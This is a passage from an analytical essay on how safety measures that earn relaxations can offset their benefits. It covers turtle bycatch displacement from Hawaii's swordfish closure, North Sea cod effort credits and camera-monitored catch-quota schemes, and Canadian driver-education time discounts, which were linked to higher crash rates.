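The council argues that closing the Hawaiian fishery may have harmed more turtles than it saved by shifting fishing to foreign boats. American buyers may replace Hawaiian swordfish with imports from countries whose boats catch more turtles for the same amount of fish. Foreign boats may also fish more in waters that Hawaiian boats leave. The council cites two studies. Rausser and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the closure of 2001 to 2004 led to 2,882 additional turtle captures in supplying swordfish to the United States. Chan and Pan estimated in 2012 that the reopening led to 842 to 1,826 fewer captures from 2005 to 2008.

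Those numbers are far larger than the Hawaiian fleet's own catch, which was 65 turtles of all species from 2005 to 2008. Even if Chan and Pan's lower figure were about thirteen times too high, the reopening would have left the total number of turtles caught roughly unchanged. If either study is anywhere near right, displacement affected turtles far more than any change in the number of Hawaiian sets did.

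Such estimates are weak because they depend on things that observers on Hawaiian boats cannot record. To count the turtles caught in producing imported fish, a researcher has to assume how much of the missing Hawaiian swordfish the imports replaced. If buyers replaced only half of it with imports and otherwise ate something else, the estimate falls by about half. The researcher also needs a capture rate for foreign boats, which is hard to know where few observers sail. Estimating displacement at sea requires an assumption about how much of the foreign fishing would have happened anyway. These totals also count a turtle from an abundant population the same as a Pacific leatherback. Chan and Pan's upper figure is more than twice their lower one, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on such choices.

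The conservation groups' legal challenge concerned a different question: whether, under the Endangered Species Act, a federally permitted fishery would appreciably reduce a species' chance of survival and recovery. NMFS counts foreign fishing among the background conditions to which it adds the effect of American boats. In that calculation, a turtle saved off another coast because Americans buy Hawaiian fish does not offset one caught on a Hawaiian hook. A group that doubts whether leatherbacks can bear any more deaths also has reason not to accept certain losses in Hawaii's fishery in exchange for uncertain savings elsewhere.

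Displacement probably still occurred, and in the direction the council describes. Americans went on eating swordfish during the closure, and the Hawaiian boats that returned in 2004 caught far fewer turtles per set than they had with the old gear. The size of the effect is much less certain, and both estimates describe the first decade of the century. By 2023 Hawaiian boats were catching 56 loggerheads per 1,000 sets. If this is because there are more loggerheads in the water, foreign boats in the same area have presumably been catching more too, and the advantage of Hawaiian fish may be as large as ever. If it is because of where and when the remaining Hawaiian boats fish, the advantage has shrunk.

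## North Sea cod: extra fishing time and quota for boats that avoid cod or carry cameras

Governments offered North Sea trawlers extra fishing time, and later extra quota, in return for measures meant to spare cod, even though these boats were less tightly controlled than Hawaii's swordfish boats, where an observer counted every captured turtle and a hard cap could end the season. The trawlers mostly sailed without observers, and for years their cod quotas limited only what they brought ashore. A crew that had used up its quota could legally keep fishing for haddock and throw the cod overboard.

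The harm here is the amount of cod that fishing kills, whether crews land or discard it. The activity is fishing effort, which EU rules measured in kilowatt-days (engine power multiplied by days at sea). A 500-kilowatt trawler that spends 100 days at sea uses 50,000 kilowatt-days.

### The EU cod plan of 2009

By the early 2000s, four of Europe's cod stocks had fallen well below the minimum that scientists considered safe. A first recovery plan in 2004 cut days at sea, but the stocks hardly improved. According to *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan* (Kraak, Bailey and colleagues, 2013), the plan gave some boats a reason to switch to finer nets, because it allowed boats using them more days at sea. The Council of the European Union replaced it with *Council Regulation (EC) No 1342/2008* (2008), which took effect in January 2009 and covered cod in the North Sea,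 west of Scotland, in the Irish Sea and in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

The new plan set a target for the fishing rate instead of the stock size, because scientists could not say accurately how large the stocks ought to be. The target was a fishing mortality of 0.4, a rate at which fishing alone would remove about a third of the fish in a year. Mortality had to fall by 25 per cent a year for a stock below the minimum level, and by 10 or 15 per cent for a healthier one, depending on its state. The North Sea had its own schedule, which the EU had worked out with Norway.

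Each year the EU set a cod quota to match the intended mortality. It also cut the permitted fishing effort of the main cod-catching fleets by the same percentage as the planned cut in mortality. Article 13 allowed a country to give effort back to boats that carried only a net that caught less than 1 per cent cod, kept cod below 5 per cent of the catch on each trip, followed an approved cod-avoidance plan, or fished in deep water west of Scotland under satellite tracking. Article 11 exempted a group of boats from the effort limit if cod made up no more than 1.5 per cent of their catch, including discards.

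An avoidance plan had to reduce cod mortality among the participating boats by at least as much as the effort cut it replaced would have. Suppose a fleet fishes 200 days a year and kills one tonne of cod a day. If the EU cuts it to 150 days, it kills 150 tonnes with ordinary nets. If it adopts nets that catch 25 per cent less cod, it can fish all 200 days and still kill 150 tonnes. The extra 50 days cancel the whole saving the new nets would have made over 150 days, so the rebound is 100 per cent, as the Council intended. Cod deaths still fall by a quarter from their old level, and the fleet can choose how to achieve the cut. But this leaves no margin, so if the nets work less well than expected, the fleet kills more cod than planned.

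The conditions based on percentages of the catch were weaker because a boat could meet them without catching less cod. A boat that catches 2 tonnes of cod in 100 tonnes of fish exceeds the 1.5 per cent limit. If it fits a finer mesh and catches 150 tonnes of fish, including the same 2 tonnes of cod, it qualifies for unlimited days. A boat can also qualify because cod have become scarce where it fishes. Kraak and colleagues thought this was the more likely explanation for some of the exempt boats that fished for saithe or for *Nephrops*, the small lobster sold as scampi. Continued fishing by these boats could stop cod from returning to those areas.

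### Scotland's Conservation Credits

Scotland used Conservation Credits, a scheme it had begun in 2008, to allocate days at sea under the new EU plan. Officials, fishermen, scientists and environmental groups ran the scheme together. The rules for 2010 appear in a note to the Scottish Government's *The Sea Fishing (Restriction on Days at Sea) (Scotland) Order 2010* (2010).

A boat first applied for a basic allocation. A whitefish trawler in the North Sea could take either 120 days a year or 75 per cent of its average effort in 2004 to 2007. In return, it had to carry an observer on reasonable request and stay out of every area the government closed to protect cod. *Nephrops* trawlers with fine nets also had to fit a square-mesh panel, which stays open under tension and lets fish escape.

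The boat could then earn more days by fishing only with a net from an approved list. Fishery officers inspected the net and could deduct the extra days if it did not meet the specification. A boat that broke the effort rules also risked a fine of up to £50,000. Boats with extra days could not transfer any days to others during that period.

The table shows the rewards for a whitefish trawler on the flat rate. The last column shows how much the net would have to reduce the cod killed per day just to offset the extra days.

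| Net | Extra days | Growth in days | Break-even cut in cod killed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 mm mesh in the end of the net | 8 | 7 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 300 mm mesh in the belly | 12 | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Orkney or Shetland trawl, 600 mm belly mesh, or 200 mm square-mesh panel | 20 | 17 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Eliminator trawl or 800 mm belly mesh | 24 | 20 per cent | 17 per cent |

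These rewards are modest, and a net that halved the cod catch would still save many cod even if the boat used all 24 extra days. The scheme was more generous to boats that already caught little cod. A boat could fish for 200 days instead of 120, without fitting a new net, if cod had made up less than 2.5 per cent of its landings in 2008 and 2009. Such boats kill few cod per day, but the scheme rewarded their past record and did not require them to improve.

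When catches in an area exceeded 40 cod an hour, the government closed it at short notice for 21 days, with at most 12 such closures at a time. There were 144 in 2009. *Using fishery-dependent data to inform the development and operation of a co-management* (Holmes, Bailey and colleagues, 2011) showed from satellite positions that fishing fell in 130 of the closed areas compared with the two weeks before, usually by the equivalent of 10 to 40 hours' trawling. Fishing rose again when the areas reopened.

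Holmes and colleagues estimated from those reductions that the closures had cut the year's cod catch by 707 tonnes, or between 2 and 4 per cent of a year's international quota for North Sea cod in the period. The saving was smaller than they had predicted, although compliance was good. The estimate is uncertain because it was not tested statistically and some boats would have moved on within a fortnight anyway. In 2010 the saving was again only about half of what the scheme's designers had expected.

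The rules don't list how many boats chose each net, so the total number of days that Scotland gave back can't be calculated from them. The whitefish fleet probably got few days back for new nets. Kraak and colleagues report that few whitefish boats in the North Sea took up the selective nets, and none west of Scotland, probably because the nets also let valuable fish escape. *Nephrops* boats took them up more readily. Days returned for respecting closures may also have been built into the basic allocations, in which case counting nets alone would understate how much the limits were loosened.

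### Why cod deaths fell so little

Kraak and colleagues, who had taken part in the official evaluation of the plan in 2011, concluded that it had not achieved its planned cuts in fishing mortality. In the North Sea, fishing mortality fell by an average of 1.5 per cent a year in 2009 and 2010. It did not fall in the Irish Sea or west of Scotland. The data for the Kattegat were too poor for a reliable estimate, though fishing pressure there had probably eased.

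The evaluators considered legal discarding, rather than the returned days, the main problem. Trawlers catch cod and haddock together, and in 2005 and 2006 the North Sea held very few cod and more haddock than at any time in 30 years. A crew that ran out of cod quota could go home and leave its haddock quota unused, or keep fishing and discard the cod. The crew lost nothing by discarding, so the quota did little to limit cod deaths. West of Scotland, known cod catches in 2009 and 2010 were six to seven times the quota. Lowering the quota further might only have increased the discards.

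The effort limits were supposed to close this gap, but they started too high. Countries could choose 2004–06 or 2005–07 as their base period, and many fleets had already shrunk by 2008. A fleet that averaged 100 units of effort in the base period and used 80 in 2008 could still use 75 after a 25 per cent cut, a real reduction of only 6 per cent. After two or three years of cuts, some fleets were still fishing less than their limits allowed, so extra days made no difference to them.

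The west of Scotland is the best place to separate the two explanations. Discards on that scale can explain why mortality stayed high there, but fishing days returned for using selective nets cannot, because no whitefish boats there adopted them. Article 11 also seems to have done little direct damage. Few groups obtained exemptions, and the exempt boats took 5 per cent or less of the cod caught with regulated gear, even though their effort rose between 2009 and 2010.

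Returned days may still have added to cod deaths elsewhere. Where a quota does not stop a boat from killing cod, only the effort limit restrains it, and each returned day is another day on which it may discard cod. The evaluators listed the returned days as a probable contributor, because in most cases countries could not show that the avoidance measures had reduced mortality by the required amount. In Scotland the whole fleet took part, which left no outside boats for comparison, but other evidence favoured the scheme. The fleet's share of total North Sea cod mortality fell after 2009, and its discards fell again in 2010.

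How many more cod die when a boat gets a fishing day back also depends on which day it had given up. Irish logbooks for 2010 suggest that a skipper who loses days can drop the trips that earn least. Cutting the least profitable quarter of trips would have reduced the cod catch by only 5 per cent in the Irish Sea fishery that targeted cod, and by 7 per cent west of Scotland. In an Irish Sea fishery that caught cod by accident, it would have reduced the catch by 23 per cent. If boats that target cod give up their least profitable days first, few cod are saved when those days are cut, and few more are killed when they are returned.

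In 2009, Denmark and Sweden closed areas of the Kattegat with many cod, but let boats with selective nets fish in a large part of them. In the first year, fishing moved to places with fewer cod. By the second, much of it had moved into the closed areas, where cod were densest and boats could trawl for *Nephrops* with the approved nets. A selective net still catches some cod, so it loses part of its benefit when used where cod are denser. Even so, the closures and nets together had probably reduced the harm to cod.

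### Cameras in exchange for quota

In 2010 Scotland began a different scheme, which addressed discarding directly. Boats that landed all the cod they caught in the North Sea, under video monitoring, could receive up to 30 per cent more cod quota, plus extra days at sea. They had to stop fishing when their cod quota ran out. Applicants bid for the extra quota they wanted, and the government accepted the lowest bids first. Between 14 and 27 boats took part each year until the scheme ended in 2016, staying for four years on average.

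A boat that used to discard a lot of cod can kill less even with a larger quota, if its discards now count against that quota. Suppose a trawler lands its quota of 100 tonnes and discards another 70 tonnes, all of which die, so it kills 170 tonnes in total. If it then carries cameras and its quota rises to 130 tonnes, it has to stop once it has caught 130 tonnes, including any fish it would have discarded. It lands 30 per cent more cod than before but kills 24 per cent less. With cameras and no extra quota, it would have killed only 100 tonnes. The extra quota therefore cancels 30 of the 70 tonnes that full counting would have saved, a rebound of 43 per cent. But without the extra quota, the owner might never have accepted the cameras.

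In this example the boat discarded 41 per cent of its catch. The English authorities used the same rate, an official estimate for British trawlers in 2013, to calculate extra quota in a similar scheme. A boat that discards only 20 per cent kills 125 tonnes to land 100, so a quota of 130 tonnes would raise deaths by 4 per cent. The full 30 per cent bonus reduces deaths only if the boat used to discard more than about 23 per cent of its catch. The official rate for 2014 was 22.4 per cent, just below that threshold, according to *North Sea Cod Catch Quota Trials* (Sandeman, Royston and Roberts, 2016), the report on the English scheme by the agency that ran it.

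The 18 English boats received less than the maximum in 2015. Their extra quota was 470 tonnes, about 15 per cent of the 3,185 tonnes they caught. If they would otherwise have discarded 22 per cent, the scheme still reduced the amount of cod they killed, leaving aside any quota they leased from others. However, this calculation depends on an average discard rate, and a boat that had always discarded little would receive extra quota for changing almost nothing. Scotland's preference for low bids could have attracted such boats, because landing everything would have cost them least.

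### What boats did when someone was watching

Holah, Marshall and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *The impact of electronic monitoring on fleet wide discarding of small cod*, a study of 11,965 trips by 173 trawlers between 2006 and 2016. They had too few direct records of discards, so they measured how much small cod each boat landed at Peterhead, Scotland. These fish, roughly 35 to 46 centimetres long, are legal to sell but fetch lower prices. Crews with limited quota have a reason to throw them back and save quota for larger fish, a practice called high-grading. A boat that stops high-grading should land more small cod from the same catch.

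The researchers first modelled whether a trip landed any small cod, which 61 per cent did, and then how much it landed. They compared participants with other boats, and compared each participant's landings before, during and after its time in the scheme. They also adjusted for the weight of larger cod landed, the local abundance of small cod in scientific surveys, and how much of the year's quota remained. These adjustments matter because a boat in an area full of young cod would land more of them whether or not it discarded any.

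When officials could audit their video, participants landed an estimated 75 per cent more small cod than before they joined. Before the scheme, they had been about as likely as other boats to land small cod, so they do not seem to have been unusually careful crews who received extra quota for what they were already doing.

The improvement lasted only as long as the monitoring. For one to five months each year, while the government renegotiated the quota bonuses, the cameras stayed on the boats but officials had agreed not to audit them, and landings of small cod fell. After boats left the scheme, their landings of small cod returned to about the earlier level. Verification had to be continuous, whereas a net or a hook can be checked in a single inspection.

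The 75 per cent figure measures honesty about the catch, not the number of cod saved. A small cod dies whether it is landed or thrown back, so landing it helps the stock only by using up quota and making the boat stop fishing sooner. The government had also hoped that participants would learn to avoid small cod. Instead, on trips that landed any small cod, boats in their second year or later landed 39 per cent more of them than in their first. Holah and colleagues suggest that the freedom to lease more quota removed the reason to avoid small cod, although crews may also have failed to comply fully in the first year.

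The English cameras also showed very little discarding. Sandeman and colleagues estimated that the trawlers threw away 0.11 per cent of their cod in 2015, based on 490 of 7,455 hauls. Corrupted data or failed equipment made the video from 11 per cent of trips unusable, but the fish sizes on video closely matched those in market records, which supports the low figure. Some of the seven people who answered a questionnaire said they had moved to other grounds or used larger meshes to avoid small cod.

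### Boats outside the scheme

Camera boats had to count every cod they caught against their quota, which gave them a reason to acquire quota from other boats. For example, two trawlers might each have 100 tonnes of quota and kill 170 tonnes of cod, or 340 in total. If one joins the scheme, gets 130 tonnes of quota and stops at that limit, while the other carries on as before, the total falls to 300. But if the camera boat leases 40 tonnes from the other, it can catch 170 again. The other boat then has 60 tonnes of quota. If it still fishes for haddock as much as before, it kills the same 170 tonnes of cod and discards 110 of them instead of 70. The total is back at 340, although the camera boat has obeyed every rule.

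This is displacement, because the discards have moved to a boat that nobody films. Displacement depends on what the second boat does. If its owner leases out its quota and keeps the boat in port, the total falls. If its quota would otherwise have gone unused, leasing it lets the camera boat kill more cod without forcing anyone else to discard more.

Holah and colleagues found signs that some of this happened in Scotland. In 2006, boats inside and outside the scheme were about equally likely to land small cod. The likelihood then fell among boats outside it, which suggests that they were discarding more. The researchers propose that participants had acquired quota from these boats, leaving them without enough. They also report that official estimates of the discard rate for North Sea cod did not fall during the period.

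The evidence is only suggestive. The study did not track quota transfers between boats. Its model fits a single trend to 2006–2016, although the scheme began in 2010, so it does not show that other boats began discarding more when participants started looking for quota. Differences in where and how the boats fished could also explain part of the gap.

The English scheme gives some support to the proposed mechanism. Five of the seven respondents to its questionnaire said they had needed to lease more cod quota, and one thought the scheme had pushed up the price. In the northern North Sea, small cod's share of landings was about twice as high for participants as for other boats. Sandeman and colleagues took this as a possible sign of high-grading by the other boats, but cautioned that nobody knew what those boats had actually caught.

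The direct remedy is to put cameras on every boat in a fleet, which Holah and colleagues recommend where possible. Limiting how much quota participants could lease would also have left more for the unmonitored boats, but it would have made the scheme less attractive to join. Neither the Scottish nor the English study measures total cod deaths across monitored and unmonitored boats, so the net effect is unknown.

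### The stock and its rules in 2025 and 2026

The EU ended the cod plan's effort limits in 2016. In *Regulation (EU) 2016/2094* (2016), the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the limits had encouraged more selective fishing, but considered them an obstacle to a new landing obligation because they made it harder for boats to change gear or fishing grounds. The obligation required crews to stop discarding and count all their catches of quota species by 2019 (European Parliament, 2016). In effect, this applied the camera boats' counting rule to everyone without requiring cameras. The EU repealed the rest of the cod plan in 2018. As of 2022, no European fleet was using cameras to verify its catches, according to Holah and colleagues.

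North Sea cod remained under recovery measures throughout 2025 and into 2026. The Scottish Government's *UK national North Sea cod avoidance plan* contains the current British rules, which aim to rebuild the stock and help boats cope with a 2020 quota cut. Seasonal closures to protect spawning cod have applied since January 2020, and Britain, the EU and Norway added more from 1 January 2026.

Short-notice closures are also still in use. Officials can close a square of sea 15 nautical miles across for 21 days if an inspected haul contains enough cod. The threshold is 80 cod an hour in the northern North Sea and 60 further south, and no more than six closures can apply at once. Skippers can report large numbers of cod so that other boats move away. The plan recommends but does not require some nets from the Conservation Credits list, including the Orkney trawl, and offers no extra days or quota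 for using them.

The Scottish Government says that closures during the earlier cod plan had an observable effect on cod mortality and stock size. The estimate of 707 tonnes gives some support to the claim about mortality, but the claim about stock size is harder to justify. The spawning stock had nearly doubled from its 2006 low by 2011, but a relatively large generation of cod had hatched in 2005 and was growing up during those years. Later declines are also hard to attribute to the extra days or the camera quota, because boats from several countries fish the same stock and the number of young cod varies greatly from year to year.

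## Learner drivers: earlier licences for those who take an approved course

Several Canadian provinces have let learners who complete an approved driving course start driving alone some months earlier than other learners, an arrangement similar to Scotland's. The course is the safety measure, the shorter learner period is the relaxation, the activity is driving without a supervisor, and the harm is crashes.

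Earlier licences for learners who take an approved course are part of graduated licensing, which lets beginners onto the road in stages. British Columbia phased in graduated licensing between 1998 and 2000 for new drivers of every age. A learner there drove only with a supervising adult for at least six months, then took a road test and became a novice, who could drive alone under some restrictions. A second road test led to a full licence. A learner who handed in a certificate from an approved course could leave the supervised stage up to three months early, which officials call a time discount. Nova Scotia's discount was also three months off a six-month learner period, and Ontario's was four months off twelve.

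Supervised beginners rarely crash. *Graduated Licensing* (2006), an evaluation by ICBC, the public corporation that insures and licenses British Columbia's drivers, found that novices crashed almost ten times as often as learners for each year they held a licence. According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, crash rates are usually low during the learner period, peak when the driver first goes out alone, and fall quickly for about six months. Every driver goes through those dangerous months at some point, but an earlier licence brings them forward, after less practice, and adds to the time the person spends driving alone.

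Suppose 100 people take an approved course and drive alone after three months, while another 100 start learning on the same day without the course and drive alone after six. In round numbers from ICBC's data, 100 learners have about 3 crashes a year and 100 new novices without the course have about 30. If the course makes no difference to how safely people drive, the first group will have about 23 crashes in its first twelve months and the second 16 or 17. The first group drives alone for nine months instead of six, which is 50 per cent longer, so the course would have to cut crashes per month of solo driving by about 30 per cent to bring the first group's total down to the second's. Over four years, a cut of about 6 per cent would be enough, because the three extra months are a much smaller share of the time spent driving alone.

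### Crash rates in British Columbia

ICBC assumed in 1998 that a thorough course would outweigh any harm from the shorter learner stage. To check, it compared about 36,500 novices who had filed a course certificate with about 74,500 who had not, and followed their crashes until June 2005. The table shows crashes per 100 drivers per year, starting from the day each person could first drive alone. The last two columns show how much higher the rate was for drivers with certificates after ICBC adjusted for differences between the groups.

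| Period of solo driving | 1999–2000 group, certificate | 1999–2000 group, none | 2001–02 group, certificate | 2001–02 group, none | Excess, adjusted for age and sex | Excess, also adjusted for learner time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 38.1 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 29.6 | 26 per cent | 14 per cent |
| First two years | 34.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 | 26.9 | 21 per cent | 9 per cent |
| First three years | 31.6 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 18 per cent | 8 per cent |
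| First four years | 29.3 | 25.3 | – | – | 14 per cent | 5 per cent |

Drivers who had taken the course crashed more in every period. The excess was about as large for crashes that caused injury (25 per cent in the first year, adjusted for age and sex). It shrank as drivers gained experience, and by the end of the fourth year the two groups' monthly crash rates were quite similar.

These rates cover only time with a solo licence, so they leave out the effect of the extra months. With 38 crashes a year instead of 30, the early starters in the example would have about 29 crashes in their first twelve months, compared with 16 or 17 for the group that waited.

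Graduated licensing as a whole still reduced crashes. For learners and novices combined, the crash rate in the first year after getting a learner's licence fell by 26 per cent, from 17.8 to 13.1 per 100 drivers per year, while experienced drivers showed no such fall. ICBC credited most of the improvement to the longer learner stage, which the discount shortened. New drivers also began getting their learner's licences younger after the change, and ICBC estimated that this reduced the first-year benefit by about 6 percentage points.

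### Whether the discount caused the extra crashes

People chose whether to take the course, so the higher crash rate among those who took it could reflect who they were. The groups had begun learning at similar ages, but about two thirds of those with certificates first drove alone at 16, compared with about a third of the others. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the first-year excess in crashes, which fell from 27–29 per cent to 26 per cent.

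When ICBC also adjusted for the time each person had spent as a learner, the first-year excess fell to 14 per cent, which suggests that lost practice accounts for nearly half of the original excess. However, people who are impatient to drive alone tend to leave the learner stage as soon as they can, and they may also drive less carefully. Adjusting for learner time removes part of the effect of impatience along with the effect of practice, and researchers cannot separate the two using crash records. In a survey, new drivers said that the chance of an early licence was one of their main reasons for taking the course.

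A difference in how much people drove could also have produced the gap, because the rates are calculated per year with a licence rather than per kilometre driven. ICBC's survey found no sign that this was a major factor, and a similar study in Ontario found the same. Both relied on people remembering how much they had driven some months earlier.

In October 2003 British Columbia lengthened the learner stage to twelve months, or nine for those who took the course. Officials hoped that a three-month reduction would matter less when taken from a longer period. In their first 90 days of driving alone, course-takers under the new rules had a crash rate 24 per cent above that of other novices, after adjustment for age and sex. Under the old rules the figure had been 40 per cent. The province had also doubled the practice that course-takers had to log, from 30 hours to 60, so the longer learner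 stage may not explain the whole drop.

The comparison was also made too early to be reliable. To accumulate 90 days of driving alone before the study ended, a driver without the course had to finish the learner stage quickly, so the sample left out those who took longer. When ICBC adjusted these figures for learner time, the excess disappeared and course-takers were an estimated 4 per cent safer, but the uncertainty range was from 25 per cent safer to 21 per cent more dangerous. Only course-takers could leave the learner stage before twelve months, so it was very hard to separate the effect of the course from that of the shorter stage.

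ICBC declined to blame the course itself for the higher crash rate, but called the discount counterproductive and recommended ending it. Both judgements seem right. The case against the discount holds even if part of the gap in crash rates remains unexplained. Solo driving is far more dangerous for a beginner than supervised driving, so three extra months of it lead to more crashes unless the course makes people considerably safer, and nothing in British Columbia's records suggests that it did.

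### Ontario and Nova Scotia

Ontario's early results for graduated licensing as a whole were impressive. According to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Graduated Licencing*, an interim report compared more than 233,000 people who became novices in 1993, before the system began, with more than 235,000 who did so in 1995. Collisions fell by 31 per cent, and the rate of deaths and injuries by 24 per cent. These figures combine people who took the discount with people who did not, so they cannot be used to isolate the discount's effect.

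The same problem affects the main result from Nova Scotia, which adopted graduated licensing in 1994. SWOV's *Graduated licensing when it makes most difference*, a summary by the Dutch road-safety institute, reports that people who got their licences at 16 had half as many crashes as 16-year-olds had before the change. The largest reduction came during the six-month learner stage, which is again the stage that a time discount shortens.

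ICBC cites earlier evaluations by Boase and Tasca in Ontario and by Mayhew and colleagues in Nova Scotia as evidence that the discount (earlier licensing for course-takers) raised crash rates. Mayhew told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2007) that trained young people had crashed more often than untrained ones under the discounts in British Columbia, Ontario, Quebec and Nova Scotia. He thought they might have more skill but less practice. The article gives no crash rates, so it supports the direction of British Columbia's finding but not its size.

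### Earlier licences without a discount

A course can lead teenagers to drive alone sooner even if the law offers no reward for taking it, because it teaches the skills that the licence test requires and gives students a reason to learn sooner. American researchers noticed this in the 1970s, when they began to count crashes per teenager as well as crashes per licensed driver. If a course doubles the number of 16-year-olds who drive and leaves each driver as dangerous as before, crashes per teenager double but crashes per licensed driver stay the same.

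Robertson and Zador (1978) compared 27 states in *Driver education and fatal crash involvement of teenaged drivers*. States where more 16- and 17-year-olds took driver education at school had many more licensed drivers of that age, and no fewer fatal crashes per licensed driver. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the students who took the course at that age got a licence they would not otherwise have had. However, states differ in other ways too, and families who depend on cars might want both more courses and more young drivers.

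Connecticut provided a better comparison soon after, when the state stopped paying for driver education in 1976 and nine school systems dropped it. *Crash involvement of teenaged drivers when driver education is eliminated* (Robertson, 1980) compared these communities with others of similar size that kept the course using local money. Where the course ended, far fewer 16- and 17-year-olds got licences, and crashes involving that age group fell substantially. Education Week (1981) reported a net drop in licences of 57 per cent from the number expected if the course had continued.

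The students did not choose whether their school offered the course, so individual enthusiasm cannot explain this result. But the communities that dropped the course may have differed from those that paid to keep it. Some of the crashes avoided at 16 and 17 may also have happened later, after the teenagers learned to drive at 18. Whether total harm fell over a lifetime depends on how much safer people are when they start driving later.

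### The randomised trials

Trials that randomly assign students to a course avoid the problem of self-selection. Roberts and Kwan found three such trials, with 17,965 participants in total, in their Cochrane systematic review, *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (2001, last updated 2006).

By far the largest trial of driver education took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, where researchers assigned 16,338 high-school students to one of two courses or to no formal course. Among the trained students, 87.3 per cent got a licence, compared with 84.3 per cent of the others. Over the following two to four years, 27.5 per cent of the trained students and 26.7 per cent of the untrained students crashed at least once while driving.

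Dividing the number of students who crashed by the number with licences gives almost the same rate for both groups, 31.5 per cent for the trained and 31.7 per cent for the untrained. This is only a rough check, because some students may have got a licence after the count ended. But it suggests that crashes per student were slightly higher in the trained group because more of its students were driving, with each driver about as likely to crash. The rise could also be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 2 per cent fall to a 9 per cent increase.

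Researchers have argued about the DeKalb study for decades. According to IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, the original analysis found no overall effect on crashes per student, but it did find fewer crashes per licensed driver among trained students during their first six months with a licence. Two later teams accounted for how much sooner the trained students had got their licences and concluded that training had raised crashes per student. Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, a critique for California's licensing department, agreed that the course had increased teenage accidents by promoting earlier licensing. The evidence against a large benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm.

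A New Zealand trial with 848 students found a much stronger effect on timing. Trained boys got their licences after an average of 111 days, compared with 300 days for untrained boys. For girls, the averages were 105 and 415 days. About 16 per cent of trained students crashed within 18 months of the trial's start, compared with 14.5 per cent of the others, but the trial was too small to show whether the difference was real. In an Australian trial, 42 per cent of young men crashed after getting their licences, whether or not they had taken a course. It counted crashes only after licensing and had no data on how soon people got their licences, so it could not have detected harm from earlier licensing.

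Roberts and Kwan concluded that driver education leads to earlier licences and may modestly increase the number of teenagers who crash. They recommended that nobody offer it outside a randomised trial. They also worried about a British programme that sent driving examiners into schools to give a 50-minute talk that covered the driving test at length but included no driving practice. They calculated that if the talks raised the share of teenagers with licences by 2 per cent, 27 more teenagers might be killed or seriously injured each year. Their recommendation is stricter than the crash results alone would justify, since none of the three trials found a statistically clear increase, though the evidence that training leads to earlier licences is much stronger.

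### The case for driver education

Defenders of driver education object that the DeKalb trial is old and that researchers still dispute its design. *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, a study from Nebraska, mentions disputes over the control group and statistical methods. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* notes that the trial predates both graduated licensing and current training standards. It also cites research in which American states with longer learner periods and compulsory training for 16-year-olds reported lower crash rates. Because those states combine training with a longer wait, their crash rates cannot show how much the training contributes.

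Peck himself raised a better objection in 2011, according to IIHS. Graduated licensing delays licences for all teenagers, so a course has less effect on how early they can start driving. If everyone has to wait a year, a course that prepares people for the test in three months cannot get them on the road sooner, and even a small improvement in skill would be a net gain. This is a good reason not to apply the DeKalb result to every modern course, but it is also an argument against time discounts, which let course-takers start earlier again.

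Nebraska researchers followed about 31,000 people who got provisional permits in 2003 or 2004. They told the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2016) that more of those who had taken driver education reached their mid-twenties without a crash or a traffic ticket, and that this advantage was still growing eight years after the course. The study was unpublished at the time.

The trainees were not assigned at random, and few Nebraska schools still taught the subject by 2016, so the families who arranged a course may have been more careful or better off. A gap that keeps growing for eight years could mean that early lessons shape later habits, but it could equally come from a lasting difference between the people in the two groups. In British Columbia the difference was reversed and faded within four years, which shows how much such comparisons depend on who signs up and what they get for taking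 the course.

Reviews of the wider literature have not found the benefit that defenders expect. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, covers two reviews of programmes for teenagers and lists no reduction in crashes for either, though one of them is Roberts and Kwan's. A course may still work, but this evidence gives a province granting a discount little basis for assuming that course-takers are 30 per cent safer, or even 6 per cent.

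### What a certificate proves

Officials could check both that a boat carried turtle hooks and that the hooks reduced captures, but a driving-course certificate is meant to show only that the student completed the lessons. In Ontario, it often failed to show even that. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2023) found that 11 of the 14 driving schools it sampled had let students shorten or abandon their in-car training and had given them certificates anyway. The sample may not represent the whole province, but the Office also reported that the transport ministry provided limited oversight of schools and instructors. In a follow-up, *Driver Training and Examination* (2025), the Office reported little progress on a quarter of its recommended actions, including tools to deter prohibited training services.

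Accurate certificates would not have solved the problem. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, notes that the DeKalb course improved students' knowledge and skills, but that nobody has shown that such improvements make driving safer in the long run. Skill also does little to restrain a driver who is tired, showing off to friends or in a hurry.

In British Columbia, novices who passed the road test on their first attempt had a crash rate 31 per cent lower than those who needed three or more, after ICBC adjusted for age, sex, learner time and whether they had taken the course. Course-takers were more likely to pass first time, at 75 per cent compared with 62 per cent of the others, yet they crashed more often. A test result can predict risk among people who prepared in the ordinary way and still be a poor guide to people whose training was designed to help them pass. ICBC thought that teaching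 to the test might be acceptable if the test measured readiness to drive alone, but it did not know why people who passed easily crashed less.

If the course does not reduce harm per unit of driving, there is no safety gain for the extra driving to offset, so rebound cannot be expressed as a percentage of that gain. Every crash in the added months of licensed driving is an additional crash. The teenagers gain some mobility, which may matter a great deal to a family far from a bus route, but a province could grant that openly by shortening the learner period for everyone.

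British Columbia kept its time discount for course-takers when it tightened the rules in 2003, and ICBC recommended removing it in December 2006. ICBC feared that without the discount too few people would take the approved course for it to survive, and it suggested finding a different reward that would not let learners drive alone sooner. CMAJ reported in 2007 that many Canadian jurisdictions still shortened the learner period for course-takers, and that British Columbia, Nova Scotia and Prince Edward Island were revising their licensing laws.

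## Mexico City: cars that pass an emissions test are exempt from driving bans

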